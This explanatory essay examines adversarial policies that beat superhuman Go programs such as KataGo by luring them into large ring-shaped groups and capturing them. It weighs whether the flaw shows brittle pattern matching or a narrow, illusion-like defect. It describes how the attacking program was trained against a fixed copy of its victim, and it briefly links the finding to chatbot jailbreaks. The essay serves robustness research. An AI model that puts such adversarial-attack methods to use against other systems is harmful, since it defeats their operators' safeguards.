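# Whether exploits of superhuman Go programs show brittle pattern matching or a narrow, illusion-like flaw

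## Go, KataGo and the cyclic attack

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his time, by four games to one at the board game Go. Go programs have pulled further ahead of human players since then. David Wu released KataGo, an open-source Go program, in 2019. Professionals play against it and use it to analyse their games, and with enough computing time per move it is far stronger than any of them.

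KataGo also has a weakness that much weaker players can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The second program is otherwise poor at Go, and a novice on the research team beat it comfortably. KataGo beats professionals, the second program beats KataGo, and a novice beats the second program, so no ranking of players by general strength can explain all these results. How to interpret KataGo's weakness is disputed, and the answer depends on details of the game, the program and the attack.

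### Groups, liberties and capturing races

The players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. A stone stays in place unless it is captured. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, counting a few extra points (the komi) that White gets for moving second.

Stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four, while a long group may have twenty. An empty point that touches the group in two places still counts as one liberty. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is.

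A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, which Go players call eyes. An enemy stone placed in one eye has no liberties and captures nothing as long as the other eye is open. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead. Its stones may well stay on the board until the end of the game, because its owner cannot rescue them and the opponent does not need to capture them.

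The whole attack depends on an exception, which arises when the surrounding group also lacks two eyes and enemy stones have cut it off from the rest of its side. Each group can then survive only by capturing the other, so the players enter a capturing race, filling each other's liberties one move at a time. If both groups have five liberties and share none of them, the player whose turn it is wins the race. If one group has six and the other five, the group with six wins no matter who starts. A player who miscounts by a single liberty can therefore lose a group of forty stones, and usually the game.

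### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines one neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output suggests moves by giving each possible move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win.

The search (Monte Carlo tree search) uses both outputs to play out possible continuations before each move. Every simulated continuation adds one position to a growing tree, and the number of simulations per move, counted in visits, is the usual measure of how much searching the program does. At each of KataGo's own turns inside the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest score on this formula, which is slightly simplified from the one that Wang and colleagues give:

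V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value output over all the positions the search has examined after move *c*. P(c) is the probability the policy output gave to that move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n(c) is the number that went on to *c*, and α is a constant. The first term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well so far, and the second towards moves with a high policy probability and few visits. On the opponent's turns, a mirrored version of the rule picks the reply that looks worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo plays one of the most-visited moves.

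The search thus depends on the network both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to. A real result replaces the network's estimate only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. A move to which the policy output gives a one-in-a-thousand chance will get very few visits, unless the first ones return good values.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's policy output to imitate the moves that the search settled on, and its value output to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest version that had a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments. It had trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that the training took at least 15,881 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor.

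Without search, playing directly from its policy output, this version of KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 points above that of the world's top-ranked player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97 games in 100. They extrapolate these figures from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals and is linked to KataGo by a chain of matches between programs. Each link assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin. The attack breaks that assumption, but it requires an opponent built for the purpose, and nobody seriously doubts that KataGo at these settings beats professionals who play ordinary Go.

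### Training an adversary

Self-play produces a program that plays well in general. Wang and colleagues wanted a program, the adversary, that would learn whatever worked against one particular opponent, the victim. They therefore replaced self-play with what they call victim-play, in which the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own turns.

The adversary also used a modified search. Ordinary search models the opponent as playing the way the program itself would, which is sensible in self-play but not against a different opponent. In the modified search, whenever it was the victim's turn in a simulated continuation, the adversary sampled a reply from the policy output of KataGo's own network, so its planning took the victim's mistakes into account. The attacker must be able to run a copy of the victim, which anyone can do with an open-source program, but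 doesn't need to inspect the network's weights. In the games themselves, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

This model of the opponent was inaccurate in one respect, because the simulated KataGo chose moves from its policy output alone, while the real one searched first in most of the important tests. A variant that also simulated the opponent's search was more accurate but far too slow for general use.

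The adversary began with random weights and a much smaller network than its victim's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo and learned little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger versions as it began winning often enough. Once it reached the strongest network, they gradually increased that opponent's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

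The first adversary this procedure produced exploited the way computers score Go. A game ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered across the large area KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo then passed too. Two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. Under the computer rules, however, those stones stayed on the board and spoiled KataGo's claim to the empty points around them, so the adversary won on points. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that many Go players doubted this was a real exploit. Passing was still an error by KataGo's own standards, because KataGo had trained under those rules. But the pass attack is weak evidence about what KataGo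 understands of living and dead groups. It depends on a scoring convention, it stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits or more, and a hand-written rule against premature passing defeated it in all 1,000 games played.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it learned the cyclic attack in stages. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning when KataGo played without search, by leaving large groups short of liberties in messy positions full of half-captured stones. Those groups usually had ordinary shapes, and the trick almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From around 270 million steps onwards, the adversary relied mainly on rings. It didn't begin to win consistently against a victim that searched until near 500 million steps, when it had learned to set the trap several moves before the capture.

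### A cyclic attack, stage by stage

A cyclic group is a large group whose stones connect in a ring, usually around an enemy group. Such groups are very rare in normal play. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form one and then captures it. On the project's website, under *Game analysis*, the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, comments on a typical game. An earlier version of the adversary plays White, and KataGo plays Black with the passing rule and 1,600 visits.

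The adversary's opening moves were bad, and by move 9 KataGo put its own chances of winning above 90%. At move 20 the adversary started building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By any normal judgement this inner group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary kept close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because a program already strong in an area will ignore several enemy moves there before it answers one.

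KataGo surrounded the inner group, as a human opponent might have done, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. At this point KataGo was far ahead and the ring was in no immediate danger.

At move 74 the adversary began to use its apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves it built a second, outer encirclement that cut the ring off from the rest of Black's position. The large space inside the ring was not an eye, because it held a white group with enough liberties that Black could not simply capture it. KataGo was in a capturing race but did not play it as one. A contributor to the Online Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* worked out the same mechanism from the published games: the inner stones use up the ring's liberties from within while the attacker fills the rest from outside, and KataGo keeps playing as though the inner stones posed no threat.

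Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a wide margin. Pelrine thinks a person who had been playing for only a few months might have found that move. After move 189 there was no defence. KataGo played on for another 109 moves and lost by 83.5 points.

### Results against KataGo

The strongest version of the adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when the same program used 4,096 visits per move, which is well into the superhuman range. The adversary never used more than 600 visits per move.

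A program that isn't allowed to pass sometimes has to make a harmful move, so the patch could have caused KataGo's losses. Another adversary that Wang and colleagues trained did win this way, by steering the patched KataGo into local standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and it lost to KataGo without the patch. But the cyclic adversary also beat the unpatched program, winning all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search and 973 of 1,000 at 4,096 visits. More search lowers the adversary's win rate, though it still won most of its games when KataGo had ten million visits per move.

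Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and roughly a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The attack was still hard to find. KataGo had been in public use for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

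Odd play alone does not account for the results. The researchers tried simple scripted strategies, such as placing random stones around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves. One of them won nearly half its games as White against the unpatched program without search. None did well once KataGo had as few as four visits, or against the patched program even without search. The adversary had found a more specific weakness than KataGo's unfamiliarity with such games. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary neither built rings nor won.

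One capture decides each of these games, so the scores are lopsided. The project's page *Cyclic attack* includes ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

KataGo's own estimates show how completely it misjudges the position. In a typical lost game, according to Wang and colleagues, its value output stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only at the very end, often one move before the capture. KataGo therefore cannot be detecting the danger and accepting it as a reasonable risk. The adversary's estimate for the same game moves slowly and is less extreme. KataGo's estimate does not always collapse all at once, though. In another game in *Game analysis*, KataGo with 4,096 visits gave itself a 91% chance at move 248 and less than 1% at its next turn. Its estimate was back above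 99% at move 254, then fell, recovered and fell again before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The players were fighting a ko at the time, in which the two sides take turns capturing a single stone on the same spot. Some of the swings may come from the ko, whose outcome is hard to foresee in any position, and others from a search that found the capture on one turn and missed it on the next.

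Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten it had formed its ring, or come within one stone of doing so. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but did not, in some cases because it simulated KataGo without search and so missed defences that the real KataGo found. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group. KataGo may have recognised the threat, but Pelrine notes that the saving moves were also the sort of routine moves a player far ahead makes to tidy up the board. Ten games are a small sample, but they suggest that the win rate, if anything, understates how often KataGo misjudges a ring.

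### Human players on both sides

Pelrine studied the records of the adversary's games, learned the strategy and then used it himself without any help from a computer. He is a strong amateur, ranked 6 dan. The American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023), relaying a Financial Times report, describes him as "one level below the top amateur ranking". He is much better than most Go players but much weaker than the professionals whom these programs routinely beat.

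On the Go server KGS, he won fourteen of fifteen games against JBXKata005, a bot that runs a customised KataGo and was the strongest available there at the time. In the one he lost, according to *Human games*, the project's page on these matches, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The strategy also requires the skill to hold enough of the board for the capture to be decisive. A member of the Online Go forum who tried the attack after reading about it killed a large KataGo group and still lost.

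Pelrine then gave the same bot a handicap of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. Nine handicap stones are nine free opening moves, spread over the whole board. With that advantage a professional would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine, practically every time, so ordinary skill cannot explain a win by a player of Pelrine's strength. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had an inner group in place by move 38, though it was slightly harder to set up than usual because the bot's extra stones already surrounded it. The outer encirclement was complete by move 141 but full of holes. The bot could have made a living position inside it or captured important white stones, but it did neither and resigned by move 227.

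Pelrine also beat KataGo running at 100,000 visits per move, in a game that Wang and colleagues used to introduce the attack in their conference talk. Around move 100, KataGo had closed a ring around his small white group in the top right corner and controlled about fifty more points of the board than he did. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that corner.

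The games come from a member of the team that found the attack, and a human can keep practising on a bot that does not learn between games. But other people have repeated the feat. One forum member posted a win by the same method over a KataGo bot, though the bot was limited to 50 playouts, below the level that Wang and colleagues count as superhuman. Players elsewhere have used the method against several other strong programs. The attack cannot depend on one exact sequence of moves or on a pattern of stones too subtle for a human to notice, because people can learn it and Pelrine had to adapt it to a different opponent and board each time.

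Tony Wang, the paper's first author and by his own account a weak amateur, played the strongest cyclic adversary twice. He won by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play the adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank (kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve, and the dan ranks begin above that). The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it was playing a human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponent would have helped much, because the adversary does badly even against versions of KataGo that it did not train to beat.

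The adversary's general strength cannot explain its wins, so the explanation must lie in how KataGo handles rings of stones. There are two main accounts. On the pattern-matching view, the programs never had the robust general concepts their play seemed to show, such as group safety, and the exploits revealed this. On the narrow-flaw view, the programs understand the game and look ahead, but large rings mislead them in one limited respect, much as an optical illusion misleads a person with good eyesight.

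## The case that the programs match patterns without grasping concepts

In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw Pelrine's fourteen wins in fifteen games as support for his doubts about AlphaGo. He had "always wondered" whether it understood Go or relied partly on "massive data without true depth", and in particular how it would handle odd styles of play not covered in its training.

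Strong play against ordinary opponents cannot settle that doubt. A program trained on tens of millions of games may choose good moves because it understands the position, or because it has learned which moves tend to work in which arrangements of stones. Both explanations predict the same results until someone steers the game into positions unlike those in the training games. The cyclic attack does this, and an amateur can use it to beat KataGo. Marcus concludes that nobody can be sure such a program will generalize to new circumstances, however good it looks. He adds that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a neural network and doesn't imply conceptual depth.

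Marcus also quotes a message in which Adam Gleave says that, before the team found an attack, they built by hand a position that KataGo badly misjudged. This convinced them that the program had major blind spots. So people who doubted KataGo's understanding could produce a failure by thinking about the game.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the attack paper, drew a similar lesson in a remark to the Financial Times that Marcus quotes, saying that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Russell's paper calls KataGo superhuman, so his objection must be to inferring intelligence from winning games. David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". On the pattern-matching view, the worst cases are more informative because ordinary games mostly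 produce positions like those the program trained on.

A Go player who posts as Taran on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, compared KataGo with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Careful preparation might well find flaws in Carlsen's play, but Taran would expect only another top grandmaster to be able to exploit them, whereas a far weaker player can exploit KataGo's. Another member objected that finding the attack took a huge number of queries to a copy of the program. Nobody can query a copy of Carlsen, so nobody knows whether human experts lack such flaws or whether the flaws exist but haven't been found.

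### Intuition without a bridge to logic

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, says where in the program the depth is missing, which Marcus does not. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, he places the gap between the network and the search. He thinks of the network as intuition, which judges a position at a glance at a level hardly any human can match, and of the search as logic, since it follows the rules of the game exactly. Human players use each to correct the other. When they work out a local fight and realise that a group is a move short, they reassess the whole board. Cohen argues that current Go programs have no mechanism for this and win anyway because their intuition and their tactics are each so strong.

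Capturing races expose the gap because a player can split them into parts. A person counts the room a group has in each area and adds up the counts, since the order of the moves makes no difference. A search follows moves in sequence, so it also has to deal with the different orders, and three separate sequences of five moves each can be interleaved in 756,756 ways. Cohen therefore regards the exploits as signs of "systemic limitations" and expects that a program that better connected intuition and logic could play much better with far less computing.

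He overstates the separation, since KataGo's search corrects the network's first judgement of a move and the network trains on the result. Still, human players routinely work out a fact about one group, such as that it has nine liberties, and then apply it in every other line of play, which the search does not do.

### The argument from general rules

A commenter on the post in which Gleave and colleagues explained the attack states the charge more precisely. The commenter writes that Go involves intuition and search, but also something like proving theorems. For example, a group with two eyes is alive, and a group with 23 liberties wins a capturing race against one with 22. Human players apply the second theorem instead of searching 23 moves deep to see who wins.

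The theorem has a short proof. Suppose that the two groups share no liberties, that neither has an eye or a way to escape, and that each player can fill one enemy liberty per turn. The player to move has a group with *a* liberties, and the enemy group has *b*. This player captures on their *b*th turn, after the enemy has had *b* − 1 turns, so the capture comes in time if *a* > *b* − 1, which for whole numbers means *a* ≥ *b*. So 23 liberties beat 22 whoever starts, and the race would take 43 or 44 moves.

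The proof does not depend on the shape of the groups. Real races often involve shared liberties, eyes, or points that a player cannot fill directly, and strong players know how to adjust the count for each. These adjustments also do not depend on whether a group closes into a ring.

The commenter had thought that strong Go programs knew such theorems, but now suspects that the programs "may just be good at faking it, most of the time". For the same reason, the commenter objects to calling the attack an adversarial example, the usual term for an input designed to make a neural network fail. That term suggests a peripheral quirk of the program, but counting liberties is close to the centre of Go.

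Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A player who has the concept of a capturing race applies it wherever its defining conditions hold.
2. In the cyclic attack they plainly hold. The ring is a single group without two eyes, enemy stones have cut it off, and anyone can count its liberties.
3. KataGo does not apply the concept there. It plays elsewhere and goes on rating its chances at above 99%.
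4. KataGo therefore lacks the concept.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute, but the first is too strong as it stands. Someone counting the guests at a round table may count the first guest twice, and nobody concludes from this that the person lacks the concept of number. If one class of errors were enough to show that a concept is missing, few people would have any concepts.

However, KataGo's error is not much like a counting slip. People make such slips only some of the time, and usually catch them if they have time to check. Wu reports that KataGo fails consistently on positions with a large ring, and even enormous amounts of search usually didn't keep it from losing to the adversary.

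The first step is more plausible if it concerns what a concept ignores. A player who has the concept of a liberty count gives answers that depend on the number of liberties and not on things unrelated to it. KataGo fails this test too. Wu edited positions from the attack so that the surrounding stones no longer connected in a loop, but kept the inner group surrounded and the other tactical features unchanged. KataGo stopped misjudging the positions, even though the edit changed nothing that should matter to the race.

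Wu's edits also limit what the argument can prove, because KataGo gets the open version of the same position right. Taran notes that it also solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. In nearly every game KataGo plays, something in the program serves the same function as the concept.

### A strong claim and a moderate one

The pattern-matching view therefore has stronger and weaker versions. The strong version is that the programs have no general concepts, only a huge stock of associations between arrangements of stones and results. Marcus's phrase about data without depth is close to this version. A reader's comment under his post is also close to it, comparing neural networks to the expert systems of the last century, which failed badly in any situation for which they had no stored rule.

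Ordinary play is hard to explain if the strong claim is true. Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, far more than any training run could cover, so soon after the opening almost every game reaches a position never seen before. KataGo plays these positions better than any human, so it must have learned regularities that extend well beyond its training examples. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that the new positions are all of familiar kinds, but a regularity that covers nearly all of Go is general in the usual sense.

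The moderate claim is that the programs have learned approximations that agree with the real concepts across the training games but differ from them elsewhere. Taran holds this view, saying that the programs learned something "pretty similar" to liberties and to live and dead groups, which worked well enough in training but failed under attack. Wu's edited positions fit the moderate claim much better than the strong one. But the moderate claim is also much closer to the narrow-flaw view, because an approximation that fails only on large rings is hard to distinguish from a concept with one defect. The two accounts differ over how many other kinds of position cause failures, and a single attack is not enough to determine that.

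### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Taran also counts the attack as a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners who study the same world converge on the same concepts, because some ways of dividing up the world are much better than similar alternatives. Go looked like an easy case. The game has simple rules and few concepts, and much of Taran's own progress as a player had come from learning to recognise liberties, live groups and dead groups. Taran was "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors would have learned these concepts robustly.

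One reply under the post calls KataGo's flawed concept of a liberty "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis. The commenter reasons that possible concepts form a continuous range and that, under the hypothesis, natural concepts act as attractors, so a learner that gets close to one should move the rest of the way. It should not settle on a concept that is almost, but not quite, that of a tree. KataGo seems to have settled on something close to the concept of a liberty. What it learned matches the real concept almost everywhere in normal play, but differs enough elsewhere for much weaker players to win.

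Another reply is that the human concept may not be the simpler of the two. It compares two rules for counting liberties. Under the first, the player collects all the empty points next to the group into a set and counts them. Under the second, the player starts from one stone, counts the empty points beside it, and adds the counts for the neighbouring stones of the group, then for their neighbours, never turning straight back. A deduction corrects for empty points that the group touches from several sides. The set rule is more elegant mathematically, but the stone-by-stone rule is easier to carry out because it needs no record of which stones have been covered. On a ring of stones, however, the stone-by-stone count returns to its starting point and counts the same liberties again. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code for branching structures and forget that some structures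 contain loops.

The commenter has no direct evidence that KataGo uses the stone-by-stone rule, though the idea is close to Wu's account of the error. Ordinary games would do little to correct the error, because Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of them contain large rings that are not already safe for other reasons. If the reply is right, learners converge on simple concepts, but what counts as simple depends on what a given learner can easily compute. Part of the hypothesis would then still hold, but there would be no reason to expect the concepts to be the ones people use.

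Other Go programs share the error. An input designed to fool one neural network often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that this fits badly with the intuition that the first solution a network finds will have its own quirks on inputs it never trained for. Wu found something similar in Go when he gave test positions with rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. All three misjudged them massively, as KataGo does, so the programs converged on the same wrong concept. But all of them learned by self-play and use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points of the board. The shared error may reflect this common design more than anything about Go.

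The hypothesis has defenders in the same discussion. One argues that KataGo "almost learned a natural abstraction", and that networks will get closer to the true concept when their designers train them for robustness. The "big strike" commenter had already objected to a similar defence, arguing that if a corrupted concept is as easy to find as the true one, it makes little sense to call the true one natural.

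Another commenter, whose intuition was the opposite of Taran's, saw the adversary's play as a further round of abstraction, applied to the errors in KataGo's concepts. Taran wondered whether the commenter meant that people can describe the attack in terms of live groups and capturing races. The adversary could have won with reasonable-looking moves that no human would recognise as a coherent strategy, but it didn't. This is some evidence that the human concepts correspond to real features of the game, but poor evidence that learners acquire those concepts, since the adversary loses to novices and may have no general concept of a race either.

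The Go case is therefore evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, which says that every capable learner arrives at the exact concept. It is consistent with a looser version, which predicts convergence only where the training data distinguish between rival concepts. But the looser version does not guarantee convergence in rare situations.

### What the view predicts

Taran's post ends with two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or there may be "a huge field of miscalibrations", so that someone can always train an adversary with a new exploit, however many problems the developers fix. The pattern-matching view predicts the second possibility.

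Rings should then be only one of many places where the programs' approximations fail. Cohen describes two other failures, the premature passing that the first adversary exploited and what he calls the gift attack. In a gift attack, the program gives up stones for nothing, because the rule against repeating a board position forbids the follow-up that would justify the sacrifice. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack team's website, describes a game in which White prepares three places for such a gift. At move 193 Black gives away two stones and revives a dead white group, and at move 215 Black revives White's largest dead group in the same way. A member of the team also mentions two older weaknesses of Go programs: ladders, which are long chases across the board, and a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger.

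This list only modestly supports the prediction. Passing and gifts depend on special rules about scoring and repetition, and Cohen thinks programmers could patch both. Developers have already improved the top programs' handling of ladders and the Flying Dagger enough that nobody can consistently win with them. The cyclic adversary's early trick of trapping ordinary groups almost never worked against KataGo at superhuman settings. A reliable exploit in ordinary fighting, against a program that searches and with no ring or unusual rule involved, would be much better evidence for the view.

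If the programs only match patterns, patches should not generalise either, because a program would learn each patch as one more pattern. A commenter under Taran's post imagines an adversary that wins by making rings in the top left corner until KataGo, trained against it, learns to avoid them there. The adversary then wins in the top right. KataGo learns to avoid rings in that corner but forgets about the first, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely. A person who understood why the first ring died would not need a separate lesson for each corner. Early attempts to defend KataGo did fail, but that may also be because the training was too short or too uniform.

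On this view, larger networks and more self-play should do little to remove the weakness, although Gleave and colleagues note that many people expected such weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough. More self-play mostly produces more games of the same sort, and if large rings remain rare in them, the extra training will do little to teach a larger network the correct rule. Its average strength should therefore rise much faster than its worst-case strength. The moderate claim supports this prediction less firmly than the strong one, since a larger network might have the capacity to learn the correct rule as well, if its training games include enough rings.

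Finally, if this view is right, other systems should fail in similar ways, because the argument is not specific to Go. Marcus compares KataGo's losses with the trouble that driverless cars have in unusual situations and with the wild errors of chatbots. Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers cannot solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they are unlikely to be able to patch jailbreaks soon. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. A system that understands its domain could also have an isolated flaw, so these comparisons do not yet favour the pattern-matching view. They would if the other systems failed in many unrelated ways and new failures kept appearing after each repair.

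## The case that the flaw is narrow, like an optical illusion

The narrow-flaw view traces KataGo's losses in the same games to a local defect that reveals as little about its general grasp of Go as an optical illusion reveals about a person's eyesight. The attack team used similar language in *Human games*, where it commented on Tony Wang's win over the adversary and attributed KataGo's losses to "a subtle vulnerability".

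### Strength away from rings

If the defect is local, KataGo should still be superhuman against people who don't exploit it. A match in Seoul in July 2026 tested this against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points, and an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He still lost the first game, and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Before the match, International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reported, he called it "currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game". Afterwards he would not claim that he could win consistently even with two stones.

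In *go lives* (2026), Frank Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse said the ring attack played no part in Shin's wins. He also thought KataGo had been easier to beat than usual, because some settings that make it more aggressive in handicap games had been turned down.

Pelrine, an amateur, used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. The best player in the world, playing without the attack, received a two-stone handicap from KataGo and won two games out of three. The versions and settings differed, so these games don't show exactly how much the attack helps, but a slight general weakness in KataGo's play could hardly explain so large a difference.

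Morse believes that KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, partly because the top programs only just manage to beat one another. But programs that share a blind spot will rarely exploit it in each other's play. Shin's match is also limited as evidence, because it confirms KataGo's strength only in the positions that ordinary games produce, which supporters of the pattern-matching view already accept. Supporters of the narrow-flaw view still need a reason to treat the flaw as minor, and the comparison with human perception offers one.

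### The marks of an illusion

No prominent researcher appears to have compared the flaw in Go programs to an optical illusion at any length. A commenter did so briefly in a LessWrong discussion of Pelrine's wins, *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*. The original poster found it hard to believe that anyone could beat a Go professional with a trick that other people could easily learn. The commenter replied that optical illusions are in a sense "adversarial exploits of human perceptions", and that people readily learn to present them.

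*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, an essay on the same forum, doesn't discuss Go, but its general account of illusions fits the comparison. The visual system condenses many signals from the eyes into a short summary by relying on assumptions that usually hold. An illusion is a picture for which one of those assumptions fails. The essay treats illusions as the biological form of what machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution errors, which are mistakes on inputs unlike those a system learned from.

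The Müller-Lyer figure, a standard example of an optical illusion, has two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other, which looks longer, has fins that open outwards. Unlike a careless mistake, the illusion is widely shared and goes in the same direction every time. It also persists after someone has measured the lines.

KataGo's error is certainly systematic, as Wu showed with edited positions. But a miscount of one liberty can decide a game, so the huge swings in KataGo's estimates do not show that its misjudgement is equally huge. The Müller-Lyer illusion would have equally large consequences for someone who had bet everything on which line was longer.

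Other Go programs also share the error. Gleave and colleagues list FineArt, a strong Chinese program, among those with a similar weakness. The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero at superhuman strength and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to weak amateurs and should not win any such games, and it won them by capturing rings. The programs misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves on the way there, so an attack rehearsed against one program often fails against another. Pelrine could adapt, and he beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits per move.

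All those programs use convolutional networks. The attack team has since trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this program is also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so the shared error does not depend on convolution alone.

Shared experience may contribute as much as shared design to a common flaw, in people as well as in Go programs. In the discussion under *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, one participant notes that the strength of the arrow illusion varies between cultures. The suggested explanation is that people who grow up seeing few straight lines have less reason to learn assumptions about them. Similarly, groups hardly ever closed into large rings in KataGo's training games.

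The comparison is weakest on what happens once the truth is known. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer, but will say that they are equal and cut a piece of wood to the right length. KataGo has no obvious equivalent way to check its judgement. Its search could in principle act as a second look, but it relies on the same network. Training on rings can change the network's judgement itself, whereas measuring the lines doesn't change how they look. People can discover their own illusions and allow for them, while KataGo depends on its developers to do this. That ability is a large part of why nobody concludes from illusions that people can't see.

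Another difficulty, raised in a reply under the essay, is that researchers can alter pictures to make an image classifier commit almost any mistake they choose, whereas human illusions seem to involve a few easily described errors. The ring attack is closer to a human illusion, because the mistake is always of one kind and anyone who knows the rules can follow what goes wrong. According to the same reply, researchers who fix one class of adversarial images tend to discover another that is slightly harder to fix. If Go programs behave like that, the comparison with illusions is much weaker.

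### Chess experts and altered pictures

Illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure affect perception, but a defender of Go programs can also point to an example from expert thought. In two studies published in 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet examined the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and prevents a person from finding a better one.

*Inflexibility of experts* describes an experiment in which strong chess players looked for the quickest win in a position that contained a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many found the familiar mate and missed the shorter one. When the researchers changed the board slightly so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of the same standard found the three-move solution. The familiar idea had therefore blocked a solution that was within the players' ability. The paper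 estimates that this effect lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or roughly 600 points on the chess rating scale.

The other study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the players' eye movements. After finding the familiar mate, the players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. An expert can thus look for a better move and still examine the wrong part of the board, because the first impression steers the search. KataGo's search depends on its network's initial output in a similar way.

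KataGo's failure only partly resembles that of the chess players. They had already found a winning line and missed a faster one, while KataGo loses the game. More expert players were also less prone to the effect, but KataGo, which is stronger than any human, misses something that Pelrine thinks a near-beginner might find.

Two experiments come closer to the method behind the Go attack because they used computer-generated adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs until the images misled ten image-recognition networks adjusted to process images more as the human eye does. They then flashed each photograph for 60 to 75 milliseconds and asked people to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The alterations shifted people's choices in the same direction as the networks'.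 When the researchers added the same alterations upside down, the effect largely disappeared, so a general loss of image quality could not explain it.

The short exposure left open whether the effect would persist when people had longer to look. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered copies of one picture without the earlier time pressure. People had to choose which copy looked more like a cat, for example, even when the original picture had no cat in it. They chose the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat more often than chance would predict. This held even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 256.

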